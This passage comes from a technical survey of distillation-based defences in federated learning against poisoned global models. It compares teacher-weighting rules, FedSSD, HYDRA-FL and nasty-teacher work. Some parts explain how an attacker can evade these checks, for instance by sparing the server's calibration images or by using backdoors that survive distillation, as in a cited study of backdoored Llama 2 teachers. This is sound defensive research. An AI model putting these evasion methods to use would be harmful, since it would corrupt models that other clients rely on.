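These small probabilities can carry a lot of information, especially about classes the client has never seen. Hinton and colleagues showed this on MNIST by training a student on a teacher's outputs after removing every picture of the digit 3. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its output-layer bias for "3" was too low. After the researchers corrected that bias, it recognised 98.6% of them. A poisoned teacher can pass on false information about ships in the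 same way, and a client with no ship pictures has no examples to check it against.

A backdoored teacher also passes the check. An honest client's data contain no triggers, so the teacher's predictions match the labels and it receives a high α. Park and colleagues designed FedDefender only for untargeted attacks and do not claim that it stops backdoors.

The refined labels might not pass on a backdoor, since the teacher's outputs on clean images need not contain any trace of it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested this with language models by distilling several backdoored teachers into a clean copy of Llama 2 Chat 7B, using ordinary instructions without triggers. The teachers had attack success rates of about 20%, while the students stayed below 6%. According to the same paper, however, an attacker can construct backdoors that survive distillation.

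A client in federated learning is also worse off than those students because it starts from the backdoored weights instead of a clean model. Even if the refined labels contain no trace of the backdoor, training on them does not push the student to unlearn it. To remove the backdoor by distillation, the client needs a different teacher that it has reason to trust.

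## Deciding how much weight the teacher gets

Park and colleagues' cosine rule sets a separate teacher weight for every training example. A client can also use one fixed weight, change the weight from round to round, or give each class its own. The choice determines how much the client gains from a sound global model and how much harm a poisoned one can do.

Some methods set the teacher weight α, and others set the distillation coefficient λ. At the same temperature, a weight of α balances the label and teacher terms in the same ratio as λ = α/(1 − α), so λ = 1 corresponds to α = 0.5 and λ = 3 to α = 0.75.

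### Constants and schedules

A constant weight has to be tuned but doesn't require measuring anything. FedNTD and MOON each use one, and HYDRA-FL reduces its coefficient at the output layer by a fixed factor.

A constant weight has a drawback because the global model's quality changes during training. In *Learning Critically*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that distilling from the global model in early rounds, when it still predicts poorly, can mislead clients and slow training. They also tried several constants on CIFAR-10 at δ = 0.5 without attackers, using a loss that penalises squared differences between the teacher's and the student's raw scores. Accuracy was 72.7% with a constant of 0.01, 71.4% with 0.1 and 69.5% with 0.5. FedAvg reached 70.5%, so too large a constant can reduce accuracy even when every client is honest.

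A schedule avoids the early problem by starting the weight near zero and raising it as training goes on. SPFL, a defence against poisoning, uses a linear schedule. But a schedule raises the weight whether or not an attack is under way, and the weight is highest at the end, when few rounds are left to recover. Since a higher weight can amplify an attack, an attacker who knows the schedule can wait until the later rounds to attack.

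### Weights based on confidence

Several per-example rules use the teacher's confidence instead of comparing its prediction with the label. *Training Classifiers that are Universally Robust to All Label Noise Levels* (Xu, Quek and Chong, 2021) gives the teacher a fixed weight if its highest probability reaches a threshold, and no weight otherwise. The teacher in that paper learns from examples selected as reliable, while many of the original labels are wrong, so it deserves some trust when it is confident. A poisoned global model, however, can be confident in a wrong class. A threshold of 0.85 would admit a teacher that gives a wrong class a probability of 0.90 and exclude a good teacher that gives the true class 0.80.

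It is safer to measure how often a confident teacher is right. Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, do this with a small set of correctly labelled examples that the teacher has not trained on. They multiply the student's loss on each example that the teacher has labelled by

w = 1 / (1 + e · (r − 1))

Here e is the estimated probability that the teacher is wrong, and r is the student's loss against the teacher's label divided by its loss against the true label. If e = 0.3 and r = 5, the weight is 0.45. For a new example, both numbers are estimated from labelled examples on which the teacher and student were each about as confident as they are on the new one.

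*SLaM* (Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2023) estimates the teacher's accuracy from its margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities, by fitting a curve that can only rise with the margin. Both papers describe the teacher's errors as neither random nor adversarial, because the errors become rarer as the teacher's confidence grows.

An attacker can break that pattern. If a poisoned model is right on 90% of low-margin images and 50% of high-margin ones, with equal numbers of each, a curve that cannot fall must be flat at 70%. It then overstates the teacher's accuracy on the images where the teacher is most confident. The attacker can also confine confident errors to one class, so that correct predictions on the other classes mask them in the average. An honest client with labels does better to check each prediction directly, as the cosine rule does.

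### FedSSD: a weight for each class

FedSSD (Selective Self-Distillation), which He and colleagues introduce, combines a weight per example with a weight per class. The server needs a small labelled dataset, which could come from public data and contains 64 images per class in their experiments. Each round then works as follows:

1. The server runs the global model on this dataset and records a credibility matrix A. The entry Aⱼₖ is the share of images of class j that the model assigns to class k.
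2. It sends A to the selected clients together with the global model.
3. Each client computes a class weight for every class k: M_class[k] = Aₖₖ · (1 − max Aⱼₖ), where the maximum is over all other classes j.
4. For each training image, it computes a sample weight from the probability q_c that the global model gives the true class: M_sample = 1 − √(1 − q_c).
5. It combines the two: M[k] = M_max · max(0, M_class[k] · M_sample − 0.1), where M_max is a constant to tune.
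6. It trains on L = CE(y, p) + Σₖ M[k]² (gₖ − zₖ)², where gₖ and zₖ are the raw scores of the global model and the student.

The class weight is high if the model recognises most images of class k and rarely mistakes another class for it. For example, if the model recognises 80% of cats but also labels 30% of dogs as cats, the class weight for "cat" is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. On an image whose true class gets a probability of 0.80, the sample weight is 0.55, so M for "cat" is 0.21 · M_max. The loss uses raw scores because each softmax probability depends on all the scores, which would prevent the client from weighting one class separately.

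Since no class weight exceeds 1, the client ignores the teacher on every image whose true class gets a probability of 0.19 or less. A uniform teacher in a ten-class problem therefore has no influence, and neither does a confidently wrong one, whereas the cosine rule gives both some weight. FedSSD also penalizes a teacher more for splitting 0.90 evenly between the true class and a wrong one. Even with a perfect matrix, that teacher's M is 0.16 · M_max, against 0.45 · M_max for the good teacher. The loss squares M, so the good teacher gets about eight times as much weight, compared with 1.4 times as much under the cosine rule.

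The cut-off also works as a schedule, based on the model's quality instead of the round number. He et al. found that accuracy rose about as fast as with FedAvg at first and was higher after about ten rounds.

Their main experiments set δ = 0.5 and used ten clients, all of which took part in every round and made ten passes over their data. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

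| Dataset | FedAvg | FedNTD | MOON | FedSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 22.8 | 27.2 | 23.9 | 27.4 |

FedSSD matched FedAvg's 100-round result on CIFAR-10 in 33 rounds. MOON beat FedSSD on CIFAR-100, and FedSSD's lead over FedNTD on Tiny ImageNet is within the variation between runs.

He and colleagues say FedSSD's advantage over FedAvg is larger on more heterogeneous data, but their results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, FedSSD won by 3.7 points when each client held two of the ten classes and by 1.5 when each held five. With Dirichlet splits, however, the gain was 0.7 points at δ = 0.1, 2.9 at δ = 0.5 and 0.6 at δ = 10.

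The adaptive weights account for only part of the gain. At its best setting, FedSSD reached 73.5%, 0.8 points above the result with the best constant coefficient. That difference is less than two standard deviations of FedSSD's results between runs. The weights mattered more when the coefficient was too large. At 0.5, FedSSD still reached 71.4%, while the result with a constant coefficient fell to 69.5%.

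Anyone reimplementing FedSSD should tune M_max from scratch. He et al. report a best value of 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Because the published loss squares M, each squared score difference has a coefficient of at most 0.00008 at that value. Such a small term surprisingly adds almost three points, so the code may apply the weights differently from the formula.

### When the matrix describes a poisoned model

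He et al. built FedSSD for heterogeneous data and tested it without malicious clients. If the server is honest, an attacker cannot alter the matrix directly, but can influence it by shaping the model that the server measures.

The matrix should work well against crude attacks. Suppose malicious updates make the global model call 60% of cats dogs. The recall for "cat" is then at most 0.4, and the second factor in the class weight for "dog" is 0.4, so neither class weight can exceed 0.4. On an image whose true class gets 0.80, this cuts the distillation loss for those two classes to a fourteenth or less of its value under a perfect matrix. Because the server's images also cover classes that a client lacks, a client without ship pictures can learn from the matrix that the global model no longer recognises ships.

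A careful attacker can hide the damage from the measurement. The server's images contain no triggers, so a backdoor does not affect the matrix. Changes to the probabilities of less likely classes don't affect the matrix either, as long as the model's top answer stays the same. If the server uses public images, the attacker may be able to obtain them and design updates that preserve accuracy on those 640 images while lowering it elsewhere.

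The server can also miss small attacks. With 64 images, a measured recall of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.05, so the server cannot distinguish a five-point drop in recall in one round from sampling noise.

An attacker can also exploit the cut-off. With a sample weight of 0.55, distillation for a class stops once its class weight falls below 0.18. Damaging the model's recognition of ships can therefore switch off distillation for "ship" at every client, and clients without ship pictures then forget the class as they would under FedAvg. That is still better than learning from a broken teacher, but it removes the protection against forgetting from the clients that most need it.

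Without a server dataset, clients would have to estimate the class weights from their own data. *CRAD* (2026) does this for clients that learn from one another without a trusted server. A client first filters its teachers by how well they agree, then weights the rest by how precisely it can estimate their accuracy on each class. Precision matters because a client may have few examples of a class. If a teacher is 80% accurate on a class and the client has five pictures of it, the estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and with no pictures the client cannot estimate the accuracy at all. The agreement filter also does not carry over to ordinary federated learning, where the client has only one global model to learn from.

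### The best weight in an idealised case

A simple calculation gives a reference point for these rules. Suppose an image is ambiguous enough that careful annotators would disagree on its label. Let p* be the true distribution over classes and y the one-hot label that one annotator gives. On average y equals p*, and its expected squared distance from p* is the label's variance, V = 1 − Σᵢ (p*ᵢ)².

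The teacher's prediction q has a squared distance of B² from p* and does not depend on the annotator's choice. The error of the mixed target is then

(1 − α)(y − p*) + α(q − p*)

When squared and averaged over annotators, the cross term vanishes because y − p* averages to zero. This leaves an expected squared error of (1 − α)² V + α² B², which is smallest at

α = V / (V + B²)

The minimum is V · B² / (V + B²), which is lower than the error of either the label or the teacher alone.

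Suppose p* assigns probability 0.9 to the main class and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, which gives V = 0.189. The table applies the formula to the four teachers used earlier to illustrate the cosine rule, with the main class as the true class. FedDefender softens the teacher's output before mixing it in, so the table also gives the best weight for the softened output. The last column assumes the annotator chose the main class.

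| Teacher | B² | Best α | Best α after softening | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.011 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 0.711 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Split | 0.395 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Confidently wrong | 1.513 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The cosine rule gives the split teacher more than twice the best weight. A fixed weight of 0.71 would make the target worse than the plain label, with an expected squared error of 0.21 instead of 0.19. For the good teacher, the rule's weight is close to the best weight for the original output, but far above the best weight once FedDefender has softened that output.

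The comparison still makes the cosine rule look better than it is, because the rule gives a good teacher almost no weight whenever the label disagrees with it. Here the annotator picks a different class one time in ten, and those labels account for 95% of V. Even without softening, the cosine rule's target has an expected squared error of 0.18 averaged over all labels, barely better than the plain label, while a fixed weight of 0.94 reduces the error to 0.01.

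A client can't use the formula directly, mainly because it doesn't know p*. It usually has only one label per image, which isn't enough to compute V or B². The calculation also assumes that the teacher's error is independent of the label, which is only approximately true if the client's earlier updates helped train the global model.

Treating each image separately makes the teacher look more useful than it is. Over many similar images, random differences between labels average out, but the teacher's repeated mistakes do not. With ten similar images and the same teacher error on each, V in the formula becomes V/10. The best weight then falls from 0.94 to 0.63 for the good teacher and from 0.11 to 0.01 for the confidently wrong one. A client should therefore rely less on the teacher for classes where it has many examples.

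The formula can undervalue the teacher when each of a client's images clearly belongs to one class. V is then zero, so the best α is also zero. But distillation can still help the client remember classes missing from its data, and squared distance from p* does not measure that benefit.

### Theory on imperfect teachers

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) derives the same formula for the reverse problem, in which many images from the photo-sharing site Flickr had unreliable labels and the teacher was trained separately on a small set with clean labels. The paper proves that the best mixture of the label and the teacher's prediction has a lower squared error than either alone if their errors are independent. The formula gives the teacher more weight as the labels get worse. For a client with correct labels and a suspect teacher, it gives the teacher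 less weight as the teacher gets worse.

If the errors are related, the best weight is

α = (V − C) / (V + B² − 2C)

where C is the average dot product of the two errors. In the setting of Li and colleagues, C cannot be exactly zero. Their true labels are 0 or 1 for each class, so if the given label and the teacher are both wrong about a class, their errors have the same sign. The mixture still beats both sources as long as C is smaller than V and B², but by less than their result implies.

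With related errors, the best weight can also be below 0 or above 1. It is negative when C is larger than V, and exceeds 1 when C is larger than B². *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) gives an example where it exceeds 1. The teacher and student have the same architecture and learn from the same noisy labels. In linear regression, a larger teacher weight reduces the variance caused by label noise but increases the bias, and under heavy noise the best weight can be above 1. With a weight of 1.5, the target is 1.5q − 0.5y, so the student learns to move away from the given label.

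They confirmed this on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, by training an output layer on features from a fixed network. With half the training labels wrong, the student beat its teacher by 5.2 points at a weight of 0.5, 8.5 at 1, 10.0 at 1.5 and 8.6 at 2. With correct labels, a student that learned only from the teacher gained nothing. An honest client in federated learning has correct labels, and a weight above 1 would push it away from them.

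*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025), a later theoretical study, also found that distillation helps mainly by correcting wrong labels. It analysed a linear classifier trained repeatedly on its own predictions, with the settings tuned for the lowest error. Without label noise, a single round of distillation improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Too many rounds made the classifier worse. Federated learning also repeats distillation, but each round brings in knowledge from other clients' data, which the analysis leaves out.

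*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The authors prove that the best mixture strictly beats the teacher unless a small change in the penalty would leave the teacher's error unchanged. The best weight is positive if a stronger penalty would have improved the teacher and negative if a weaker one would have. Their method estimates the weight without trying different values, but it relies on the teacher and student having the same training data.

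Their second paper, *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026), comes closer to the client's position, because the student can query the teacher but does not know its training data. The final prediction mixes the outputs of the teacher and of a student trained only on the teacher's predictions. Dang and colleagues show that unlabelled data is not enough to determine the best weight. The student's weight should be 0 if the true answers follow the teacher's predictions and 1 if they follow the student's, but the unlabelled inputs and both sets of predictions are the same in either case. With a small labelled calibration set that neither model has trained on, one can estimate the two models' squared errors and the average product of their errors, and then calculate the weight.

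### Why an attacker falls outside the theory

Most of these results assume that the teacher's errors come from ordinary training, and the proofs rely on this. The calibration method is an exception, since it works for any fixed pair of models, even if one is poisoned. But it finds the weight with the lowest average error on data like the calibration set, and an attacker can choose which inputs the poisoned model gets wrong.

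Suppose an attacker leaves the good teacher from the table intact on 95% of images and makes it confidently wrong on the other 5%. Its average B² is 0.086, and the best single weight is 0.69. On the attacked images, this weight raises the target's expected squared error from 0.19, the error of the plain label, to 0.73. If those images belong to a class the client lacks, the error will not appear in the client's calibration set.

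A client could instead choose the fixed weight that works best against the worst possible teacher. In the example with p* = 0.9, the worst teacher puts all its probability on one wrong class, which gives B² = 1.79 and a best weight of about 0.10. That weight guarantees an expected squared error of at most 0.17, compared with 0.19 for the label alone. This improvement is too small to be of much use, so a useful rule has to rely on evidence about the teacher, and an attacker can exploit gaps in each kind of evidence.

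### Choosing a rule

The signs of failure in the table come from the mechanisms above. Nobody has compared all these rules under the same attacks. A client can monitor some of the signs itself, but measuring accuracy on missing classes requires a labelled test set that covers every class.

| Rule | What it needs | When it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | One coefficient to tune | The global model is still weak, or poisoned | Accuracy in a simulated attack is lower than at λ = 0 |
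| Schedule by round | A final weight and a rate of increase | An attack takes place late in training | The same simulated attack does more damage when it starts later |
| Confidence threshold | The teacher's outputs | The poisoned model is confident and wrong | The teacher often contradicts the labels on images that pass the threshold |
| Cosine rule | Correct labels | The teacher splits its probability between the true class and a wrong one, or errs on classes the client lacks | α stays high at the clients while global accuracy falls on some classes |
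| Credibility matrix | An honest server with labelled images of every class | The attack spares the server's images, or pushes a class below the cut-off | Clients measure much lower teacher accuracy on a class than the server does, or the weight for a class stays at zero |
| Calibration | Labelled images kept out of training | The errors fall on a few images or on missing classes | Average accuracy holds up while accuracy on one class drops |

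## Choosing which layers learn from the teacher

A client can also limit a bad teacher's influence by choosing which layers of its network learn from the teacher. FedDefender and HYDRA-FL both use shallow distillation, which attaches a small extra output head, called an auxiliary classifier, to an early or middle layer and trains it on the teacher's predictions. Gradients pass backwards from the loss towards the input, so a loss on this head changes only the head and the layers before it.

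Park and colleagues justify this choice of layers with the finding that later layers memorise wrong labels more readily than early ones. A poisoned teacher's mistakes act like wrong labels, so the client should keep them away from the later layers.

### Where networks memorise wrong labels

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) shuffled some of the labels in image datasets and trained networks until they had memorised most of those labels. The early layers still grouped the mislabelled images by their true classes. Only the last layers regrouped them by their wrong labels, and resetting those layers to an earlier point in training recovered accuracy on new images. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) likewise concluded that early layers generalise while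 later layers memorise.

*Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a training method that gives later layers fewer passes over the data. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomised, the method raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.9%.

Later work disputes the finding. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) reset one layer at a time and found that the final layers mattered little for memorised examples. It also retrained single layers from scratch on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the memorised labels must have been stored in other layers. The layers that mattered most varied with the network and the dataset. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) found a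 similar dependence on the task in language models, and *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) showed that layer outputs still carry information about the true labels after memorisation.

Even if the original finding is right, it describes a different situation. Memorising random labels takes many passes through the data. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, accuracy on mislabelled images stayed below 20% until the thirtieth pass, whereas clients in the FedDefender and HYDRA-FL experiments make one to ten passes per round. A poisoned teacher's mistakes also need not be random. If it labels most cats as dogs, the student can learn that as a general rule without memorising individual pictures. In their closest test to this, Bai and colleagues moved 45% of labels to a neighbouring class. Their method gained only 1.8 points, which is within the variation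 between runs.

### Nasty teachers and skeptical students

The technique itself comes from research on protecting commercial models from being copied. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, introduced the "nasty teacher", a model that classifies accurately but harms any student that learns from its outputs. They train it with

L = CE(y, q) − ω · τ² · KL(q(τ) ‖ r(τ))

where q is the nasty teacher's output, r is the output of a normally trained network, and ω sets the balance. The first part keeps the teacher accurate. The minus sign makes training push its softened output away from the normal one, which mostly scrambles the probabilities of the wrong classes.

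On CIFAR-100, a nasty ResNet-18 was as accurate as a normal one (77.4%). A small student network, MobileNetV2, was 69.1% accurate without a teacher, 73.1% with the normal teacher and 3.5% with the nasty one.

Kundu, Sun and colleagues found a way round this defence in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* (2021). They trained a ResNet18 student, which has four groups of layers called blocks, on CIFAR-100 with a nasty teacher. The student reached 72.47% accuracy with distillation into its final output, 77.19% with distillation into an auxiliary classifier after the first block, and 77.55% without a teacher.

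So the shallow student avoided most of the harm but gained nothing from the teacher. Kundu and colleagues found that a normal teacher also had less influence at shallow depths, which lowered the student's result by up to 1.56 points. Shallow distillation therefore works partly like a smaller distillation coefficient, weakening the influence of both good and bad teachers.

The full method, the "skeptical student", adds self-distillation, in which one part of a network learns from another. The teacher trains a head after the second block, and the student's main output trains another head after the third. The main output learns only from the labels. With the nasty teacher, this student reached 77.25%.

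*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) found other ways to learn from nasty teachers. The idea of making a teacher undistillable has since spread to language models, and *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) built undistillable versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B.

### From nasty teachers to poisoned global models

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a nasty teacher classifies almost perfectly, while a poisoned global model performs badly whether or not anyone distils from it.

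The first consideration is which layers the attack has damaged. Ma and colleagues found that a nasty teacher's internal features look much like a normal model's, and concluded that their method mainly changes the final layer. Attacks such as STAT-OPT and DYN-OPT, however, can alter parameters in every layer. Khan and colleagues argue that shallow distillation transfers more basic knowledge, which an attack on the final output affects less. But in HYDRA-FL's FedNTD version, as in FedDefender, the student's shallow auxiliary classifier learns from the teacher's final output, which includes any errors the attack has caused.

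The second difference is in the initial weights. An honest client's later layers start as a copy of the poisoned weights, which only training on the labels can repair, whereas a skeptical student's later layers never contain the nasty teacher's weights.

One of Kundu and colleagues' results bears directly on repeated rounds of distillation. They used students of a nasty teacher to teach a second generation. A second-generation student reached only 70.99% accuracy when taught by an ordinary student, which passed the harm on, but 79.22% when taught by a skeptical student. The higher figure is better than training without a teacher.

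### FedDefender's self-distillation loss

Park and colleagues attach their auxiliary classifier after the second residual block of ResNet18, the same place that Kundu and colleagues chose. It learns the refined label ŷ, the mixture of true label and teacher output. Because this leaves the later layers without any of the teacher's knowledge, Park and colleagues add a self-distillation loss between the auxiliary output a and the main output p:

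L = CE(y, p) + CE(ŷ, a) + KL(p(τ) ‖ a(τ))

All three parts have equal weight, and τ = 2. They reach different parts of the network:

| Loss | Early layers | Auxiliary classifier | Later layers and main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refined label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The self-distillation loss does let the teacher's error into the later layers. Its derivative with respect to the main output's raw score for class i is

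(1/τ) · pᵢ(τ) · [log(pᵢ(τ) / aᵢ(τ)) − KL(p(τ) ‖ a(τ))]

The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's score is negative when the auxiliary classifier gives that class a much higher probability than the main output does, so training raises the score. If the auxiliary classifier has learned from the teacher that a cat looks like a dog, training also moves the main output towards "dog".

The true label keeps this effect small. In the earlier example, the teacher splits 0.90 evenly between the true class and a wrong one, and the refined label puts 0.51 on the true class and 0.21 on the wrong one. If training could set both outputs freely for this image, minimising the total loss would put about 0.90 of the main output on the true class, 0.03 on the teacher's wrong class and 0.01 on each of the others. Training the main output directly on the refined label would put 0.21 on the wrong class.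 The true label offers less protection for classes the client lacks, because it does not specify how to divide probability among the wrong classes.

Anyone implementing this loss has to decide which output should follow the other. The published algorithm blocks gradients only into the global model, so the main and auxiliary outputs move towards each other. Also blocking gradients into the main output would keep the teacher's error out of the later layers, but it would defeat the purpose of the loss. Kundu and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier to teach the main output only when the student had no labelled data. In that setting, the student scored 5.8 points lower with a nasty ResNet50 teacher than with a normal one when it also had access to the teacher's internal attention maps, and 0.8 points lower when it did not.

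Park and colleagues have indirect evidence that the leak is tolerable. For a round under attack, they computed the clean global model that the server would have produced without the malicious updates, then used cosine similarity to compare local models' predictions with those of the clean and corrupted global models. With FedDefender, local models were closer to the clean model (0.64) than to the corrupted one (0.53). With conventional distillation, they were closer to the corrupted model (0.61 versus 0.55). This comparison tests the refined label and the shallow placement together. Park and colleagues report no run with the auxiliary classifier at another depth, and none that leaves out only the self-distillation loss.

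### HYDRA-FL's loss

HYDRA-FL keeps some distillation at the output and adds more at an early layer. Its general loss has three terms:

L = CE(y, p) + (λ/b) · D(p, q) + γ · D(p_aux, q)

- The cross-entropy trains the main output on the true label.
- The second term is the original method's distillation loss D between the student and the teacher, with its coefficient divided by a factor b. At b = 1 it has its full strength, and as b grows it disappears.
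- The third term applies the same kind of loss to the auxiliary classifier, with a weight of γ.

For FedNTD, which compares only the wrong classes, the loss becomes

L = CE(y, p) + (λ/b) · KL(q̃(τ) ‖ p̃(τ)) + γ · KL(q̃(τ) ‖ p̃_aux(τ))

The auxiliary classifier here has no label loss, and the not-true comparison ignores the true class, so it learns only how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. Unlike FedDefender's auxiliary classifier, it has no correct label to counteract the teacher's errors.

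For MOON, which compares internal features, the loss becomes

L = CE(y, p) + (λ/b) · ℓ(z, z_glob) + γ · ℓ(z_aux, z_glob)

where ℓ is MOON's contrastive loss and z_aux is the auxiliary classifier's feature vector. Khan and colleagues leave the previous local model's features out of the notation for simplicity.

Both networks are much smaller than ResNet18. Each has two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by a few fully connected layers. Khan and colleagues tried placing the auxiliary classifier after each convolutional layer.

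### HYDRA-FL's scores under attack

The table shows HYDRA-FL's percentage accuracy in the same experiments that showed attack amplification. The last two columns compare its accuracy under attack with that of the method it modifies and that of FedAvg.

| Version and data | No attack | Attack | Against original method | Against FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedNTD, MNIST | 92.69 | 76.67 | +18.58 | +2.19 |
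| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.05 | 46.92 | 25.15 | +3.43 | −6.12 |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.1 | 57.12 | 34.25 | +1.64 | −1.42 |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.3 | 68.10 | 47.03 | +0.31 | +4.50 |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.5 | 71.22 | 52.57 | +0.06 | +4.30 |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-100 | 28.90 | 14.33 | +0.41 | +1.41 |
| MOON, MNIST | 92.04 | 76.65 | +4.33 | −0.90 |
| MOON, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.1 | 60.10 | 43.60 | +3.70 | +2.70 |
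| MOON, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.5 | 63.32 | 59.93 | +2.76 | −0.27 |
| MOON, CIFAR-10, δ = 5 | 70.55 | 68.40 | +1.40 | +0.02 |
| MOON, CIFAR-100 | 29.48 | 25.18 | +1.37 | +0.97 |

HYDRA-FL beat the original method under attack in all eleven cases. Several of the gains are too small to mean much individually, but chance alone is unlikely to have made all of them positive. Without an attack, HYDRA-FL was never more than 0.6 points below the original method.

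When applied to FedNTD, HYDRA-FL removes the amplification on MNIST but not on the most heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. Under attack on that data, it scored 25.15% against FedAvg's 31.27% at δ = 0.05, and 34.25% against 35.67% at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.05, it scored 2.23 points higher than FedAvg without an attack and 6.12 points lower with one, so it is better on average only if the chance of an attack is below about 27%. The corresponding limit for FedNTD was 19%.

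The FedNTD version's settings make its gains hard to explain. Khan and colleagues give b = 1 and γ = 2 for these runs, so they did not reduce distillation at the output and added a shallow loss with twice the weight. If aligning clients with a poisoned global model amplifies the attack, more alignment should have made the results worse. Perhaps the extra loss brings honest updates closer together, which helps the trimmed mean, as may also have happened with plain FedNTD at δ = 0.3 and 0.5.

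### Ablations on the factor b and the layer

Reducing distillation at the output improved the FedNTD version further. At δ = 0.05, raising b from 1 to 4 increased accuracy under attack from 25.15% to 28.81%, still 2.46 points below FedAvg. Khan and colleagues report similar improvements at other values of δ but do not give the accuracy without an attack at b = 4, so the effect of the change on that accuracy is unknown.

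For the MOON version, they varied both the output coefficient λ/b and the position of the auxiliary classifier on MNIST:

| λ/b | First layer, no attack | First layer, attack | Second layer, no attack | Second layer, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.41 | 68.68 | 91.78 | 68.13 |
| 0.3 | 92.03 | 72.35 | 92.92 | 73.55 |
| 0.1 | 92.04 | 76.65 | 93.93 | 72.54 |

With λ/b = 1, both positions scored below plain MOON, which reached 72.32% under attack. If that MOON run also used a coefficient of 1, adding the shallow loss without reducing the output loss made the attack more damaging. The opposite happened with FedNTD on CIFAR-10.

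Neither position is consistently better. On MNIST, the first layer was 4.1 points better at λ/b = 0.1 and 1.2 points worse at 0.3. In a separate comparison at several levels of heterogeneity, the second layer was slightly better under attack. Khan and colleagues' main MNIST result for MOON, 76.65%, is the best of these six settings under attack. With the auxiliary classifier one layer later, HYDRA-FL would have done about as well as plain MOON. Someone deploying the method would have to choose the layer without knowing which attack to expect.

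### Removing or reducing distillation at the output

Kundu and colleagues remove the teacher's loss from the main output entirely. Park and colleagues do too, although their self-distillation loss brings back some of the teacher's influence. Khan and colleagues argue for keeping a reduced loss at the main output. BDPFL, a defence against backdoors, instead gives each layer its own distillation weight.

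The best evidence for removing distillation from the final output is that distilling a nasty teacher into the first block instead raised accuracy by almost five points. With a sound teacher, removal lowers accuracy, and the drop was largest for a small student. With a normal ResNet50 as teacher on CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 reached 75.28% with ordinary distillation and 71.76% as a skeptical student. Averaging the skeptical student's main and auxiliary outputs raised its accuracy to 76.32%, but a federated system could do this only if it kept the auxiliary classifiers for making predictions.

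Khan and colleagues write that removing the output loss completely may do more harm than reducing it, but give no figures for this. In their case study, lowering λ in plain FedNTD and MOON reduced accuracy when there was no attack, which is a reason to keep some distillation. But those runs had no shallow loss to compensate, so they don't show that the distillation has to happen at the output.

Their results under attack mostly favour lowering the output coefficient further. Accuracy rose when they cut it to a quarter with FedNTD, and with MOON the best result came at the lowest coefficient they list. They may have tested removing the output loss without saying so, because their appendix gives an output coefficient of zero for the MOON experiments, while their ablation lists 0.1 for the same MNIST score. If zero is correct, the MOON results are evidence for removing the output loss. Settling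 whether to remove it would take runs that keep γ fixed and lower λ/b to zero, both with and without an attack.

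## Running a full defended round and measuring the gain

In FedDefender, an honest client performs a meta update and then a distillation step on each batch. In the meta update, the client trains a temporary copy of its model on partly wrong labels, then adjusts the original so that such a copy would still predict correctly. Park and colleagues compare this to a vaccination. *Learning to Learn from Noisy Labeled Data* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique for datasets with unreliable labels.

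### One batch, step by step

At the start of a round, the client makes two copies of the global model. One stays frozen as the teacher, and the other becomes the local model, with weights θ. For each batch of 64 images x with true labels y, the client then does the following:

1. It relabels the batch. For each image, it finds the 10 images with the most similar feature vectors in the local model, picks one of them at random and uses that image's label. The result is a set of partly wrong labels, ỹ.
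2. It takes a trial step on those labels, which gives shifted weights θ̃ = θ − η ∇CE(ỹ, f(x; θ)). Here f is the network's output and η is the learning rate, 0.01.
3. It corrects the original weights. The client measures how badly the shifted model predicts the true labels, applies the resulting gradient to θ and discards θ̃: θ ← θ − η ∇CE(y, f(x; θ̃)).
4. It runs the teacher on the batch and forms the refined labels ŷ, the mixture of true label and teacher output.
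5. It takes the distillation step: θ ← θ − η ∇[CE(y, p) + CE(ŷ, a) + KL(p(τ) ‖ a(τ))], where p is the main output, a is the output of the auxiliary classifier and τ = 2. This step also trains the auxiliary classifier.

After one pass over its data, the client sends the server θ − θₜ as usual.

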